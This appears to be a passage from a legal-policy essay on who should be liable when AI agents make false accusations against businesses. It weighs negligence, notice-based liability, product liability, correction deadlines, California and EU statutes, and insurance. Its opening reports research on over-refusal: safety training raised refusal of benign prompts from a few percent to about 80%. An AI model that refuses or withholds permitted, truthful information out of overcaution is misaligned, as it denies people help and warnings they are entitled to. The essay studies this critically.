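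Language models tend to refuse too much when developers make them more cautious. Xu and colleagues tracked refusals on a set of prompts, most of which seem harmful but are not. The smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of them after its first round of instruction training, 79% after a later stage in which it learned from preferred answers, and 81.5% at release. The larger model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. A model should refuse some of these prompts, so the rise is more informative than the final figures. The developers were not specifically training the models to avoid defamation, but the same tendency could lead a model to withhold a true report about a dirty kitchen.

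Chaturvedi and colleagues describe checking software that scores how well the sources support an answer, from 0 to 1, and flags any answer below a threshold. In their example, the sources support three of four claims, so the answer scores 0.75, below the threshold of 0.85, and a person reviews it. A higher threshold catches more false accusations but also blocks more true warnings. They want companies to record why they chose their threshold, and such a record would be useful evidence in court. But an average is the wrong measure for accusations, because an answer with nine supported claims and one invented hygiene closure would score 0.9 and pass. Operators should apply the threshold to each accusation separately.

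The agent also has options besides repeating an accusation or hiding it. It can tell the user that inspectors closed a caterer with a similar name, but that it could not confirm whether it was the same business. The user still gets the warning and has a reason to check the address.

### Liability after a complaint

Volokh would hold a company liable for false statements that it knows about and doesn't stop. As Dickinson recounts, he likens such a company to an owner who leaves defamatory graffiti on a wall after learning that it is there. The owner doesn't have to keep checking the wall for graffiti. This rule would require little work from operators and leave most true warnings in place, because an operator would have to check only statements that somebody has disputed.

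The rule does little to make an operator check in advance. Suppose ten of the 100 victims complain, and each complaint costs the operator €50 in staff time. The other 90 victims get nothing. If the operator responds promptly to the complaints, it owes nothing under this rule. Checking in advance would save it €2,000 (€400 by preventing eight complaints, plus the €1,600 in goodwill), which is far less than €10,000.

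Caterer A also never sees what the agent tells a customer, whereas graffiti is visible from the street. Liability after notice works best for errors that recur, as James Keene says his did. It also works best as an addition to liability for careless design, which Volokh accepts too.

### Careless design

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that AI companies should not be immune as a class, and that judges need to look at how a system works because their rulings will influence how companies build later systems. For example, a rule that protected an agent for quoting its sources but not for rewording them would encourage developers to build agents that quote.

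Under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. In the example, a precaution costing €10,000 prevents losses of €400,000, so an operator that omits it fails the test by a wide margin.

Mark Walters lost partly because the court measured OpenAI against industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that industry practice does not settle whether a defendant was careful. Two tugs without working radios had sailed into a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Dickinson finds the same principle in the American law on early elevators, which treated following other builders' custom as evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence. A court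 could therefore find an operator careless even if none of its rivals checks accusations.

A negligence rule can also make a check worthwhile with fewer successful claims. If courts treat the check as sufficient care, an operator that uses it owes nothing for the 20 errors that remain. Suppose one victim in 50 recovers damages. Without the check, the operator pays €10,000 in damages and loses €2,000 in goodwill. With it, the operator pays €10,000 for the software and loses €400 in goodwill, so checking costs less. If the operator were liable for every error, it would also owe damages for the remaining ones, and checking would cost more than not checking.

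This advantage disappears if negligence is much harder to prove. Caterer A would need to know what the check costs and how many errors it removes, and the operator has those figures. Dickinson suggests applying an old doctrine, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), to accidents involving complicated AI systems. Under it, a court may presume carelessness when something happens that ordinarily happens only through carelessness, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The doctrine fits AI agents badly as long as agents run by careful operators also fabricate claims. It would fit better once cheap checks catch nearly every accusation that appears in none of the cited pages.

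Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all people and AI systems doing the same task. A court would not have to understand how the model works. But Hand's test is better for making operators check. If the average for such research were 150 false accusations per million answers, the operator with 100 would pass Diamantis's test, although it had refused to spend €10,000 to prevent losses of €400,000.

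Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) addresses the prior question of whether an AI company owes anyone a duty of care over what its system tells people. Careless talk has always been common, and courts have usually not imposed liability for it when the speaker had no special relationship with the person harmed. A few rich companies now produce a great deal of such talk, which makes them attractive to sue. The danger is that a general duty to give accurate information would cover every recipe and travel tip. A duty limited to accusations against identifiable people and businesses would avoid most of that danger, and defamation law already has roughly this limit.

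### Defective products and liability without fault

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown argues for treating a chatbot that defames people as a badly designed product. In a defamation case, courts examine how a publisher handled a particular statement, but nobody at the chatbot company saw the statement before the user did. In a product liability case, courts examine the design, which people at the company did choose, and ask whether a reasonable alternative was available.

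American courts have long resisted applying product liability law to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating a poisonous mushroom. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. With an agent, unlike a book, a court can examine the software that selects and combines the facts without judging the ideas in the answer. But product liability also normally compensates injury and property damage, and leaves a lost booking to other areas of law. Brown's approach would therefore help caterer A only if courts combined its design test with defamation law's protection of reputation.

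The approach may also differ less from negligence than its name suggests. Dickinson points out that "strict" product liability has moved back towards negligence in design cases, so caterer A would need much the same expert as in a negligence case.

Defamation law itself once imposed truly strict liability. Under that rule, the victims of the 20 errors that slip past the check could recover too. The operator, which knows its own costs, would decide which precautions were worthwhile, and no judge would have to understand them.

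As the table shows, the main drawback of strict liability is that an operator can avoid it most cheaply by withholding every accusation. A negligence rule reduces this incentive but does not remove it. In the United States, strict liability also faces a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not hold publishers and broadcasters liable for defamation without fault, and judges have not settled how far that protects a private message from an AI agent. Strict liability is easier to defend when the remedy is a court order to stop, as in Munich, because the operator loses only a sentence it had no right to publish.

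### Deadlines for corrections

A correction procedure would not depend on a lawsuit. American credit bureaus normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute. In England, under regulations from 2013, the operator of a website that hosts other people's posts has 48 hours to forward a complaint to the author if it wants to keep a particular defence against a defamation claim. An AI answer has no outside author, so the agent's operator would have to investigate the complaint itself.

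For caterer A, 30 days is too long if the lunch is next week. A workable procedure could require the operator to compare a disputed accusation with its sources within two working days, and to stop repeating it in the meantime unless a source names the complainant. If the accusation turns out to be false, the operator should send a correction to users who received it recently. The operator can use stored conversations to do this without telling caterer A who those users are. Dun & Bradstreet sent its subscribers a correction in 1976 without a computer network.

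Correcting the model itself is harder, as the Holmen case showed. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawyers still disagree about whether a model contains a copy of the personal data it learned from. Researchers are developing methods to edit single facts in a model. Other methods protect personal data during training but can make the whole model less accurate. In the meantime, an operator can keep a list of disproved accusations and check new answers against it.

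The procedure starts with a complaint, so it shares the weakness of liability after notice. It can also be abused in the same way as credit bureaus' disputes, since a restaurant could complain every month and have an accurate report suspended for two days each time. Requiring a new reason for each repeated complaint would limit this abuse without burdening honest complainants much. The procedure would then prevent many second and third losses, but an operator that only answered complaints would still have no reason to pay for the €10,000 check.

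### New statutes in California and Europe

Since 1 January 2026, California's statute AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The statute creates no duty to check, so a claimant still needs a ground such as negligence or defamation. It would not have helped Walters, because OpenAI won on other arguments. It may matter more for users, since a customer whose agent sent a false accusation to a supplier can't argue in defence that the agent acted on its own.

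The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, goes further in theory. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and doesn't require the claimant to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would solve much of caterer A's problem of proof.

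But the directive doesn't cover caterer A's loss. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Purely financial loss or damage to reputation alone doesn't qualify. In the worked example, the directive would cover none of the €500,000 if the accusations cost their victims only income. Its preamble also states that information is not a product, so an operator could argue against liability even when somebody falls ill.

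If courts reject that argument, the directive might make an operator liable to a guest with food poisoning when its agent wrongly clears caterer B, but it would not make the operator liable when the agent wrongly accuses caterer A. A cautious operator would then have a reason to pass on doubtful warnings. That would offset the temptation to stay silent, but it would harm businesses such as caterer A.

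In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that fits the problem better. It would have applied to claims by companies as well as individuals, and to any kind of loss that national law recognises. Claimants would still have had to prove that the operator breached a duty of care, but the court could in certain cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's output. The proposed right to see the company's evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, and an agent for hiring caterers would probably not have counted as one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. In the example, the law might have raised the share of victims who recover damages from one in 50 towards one in 20, enough to change the operator's decision.

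### Who insures the operator

Insurance can weaken the effect of any of these rules. If an insurer pays the damages for a fixed premium, the operator's own saving from the check falls back to €1,600, so it stops checking. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging lower premiums to operators that check. If one victim in 20 recovers damages, the insurer expects to pay €25,000 a year for an operator without the check and €5,000 for one with it, so it could offer a discount of up to €20,000.

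To set such a price, an insurer has to know how often agents make false accusations and how often victims sue, but insurers have little experience of either. Some have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", the part of an ordinary business policy that pays for libel claims.

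Google can pay a judgment without insurance, but a start-up that runs an agent on somebody else's model may not be able to. A company that would go bankrupt over a large judgment has little reason to fear an even larger one. The exclusions can also leave users without cover. A wedding planner who has paid for libel insurance for years may find that it doesn't apply when their agent emails clients a false story about caterer A.

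Specialist insurance policies have begun to appear. In 2025, the start-up Armilla arranged cover through the Lloyd's market for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. An insurer offering such a policy has a reason to test the tool. But the policy is better suited to a chatbot whose accuracy drops after an update than to an agent that makes 100 false accusations a year while performing as expected.

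Dickinson considers private insurance more efficient than liability for losses that are nobody's fault, and suggests that people insure themselves against harm from AI as they do against accidents and illness. To claim on such a policy, a caterer would have to convince the insurer that it lost a booking because of a false answer the caterer has never seen.
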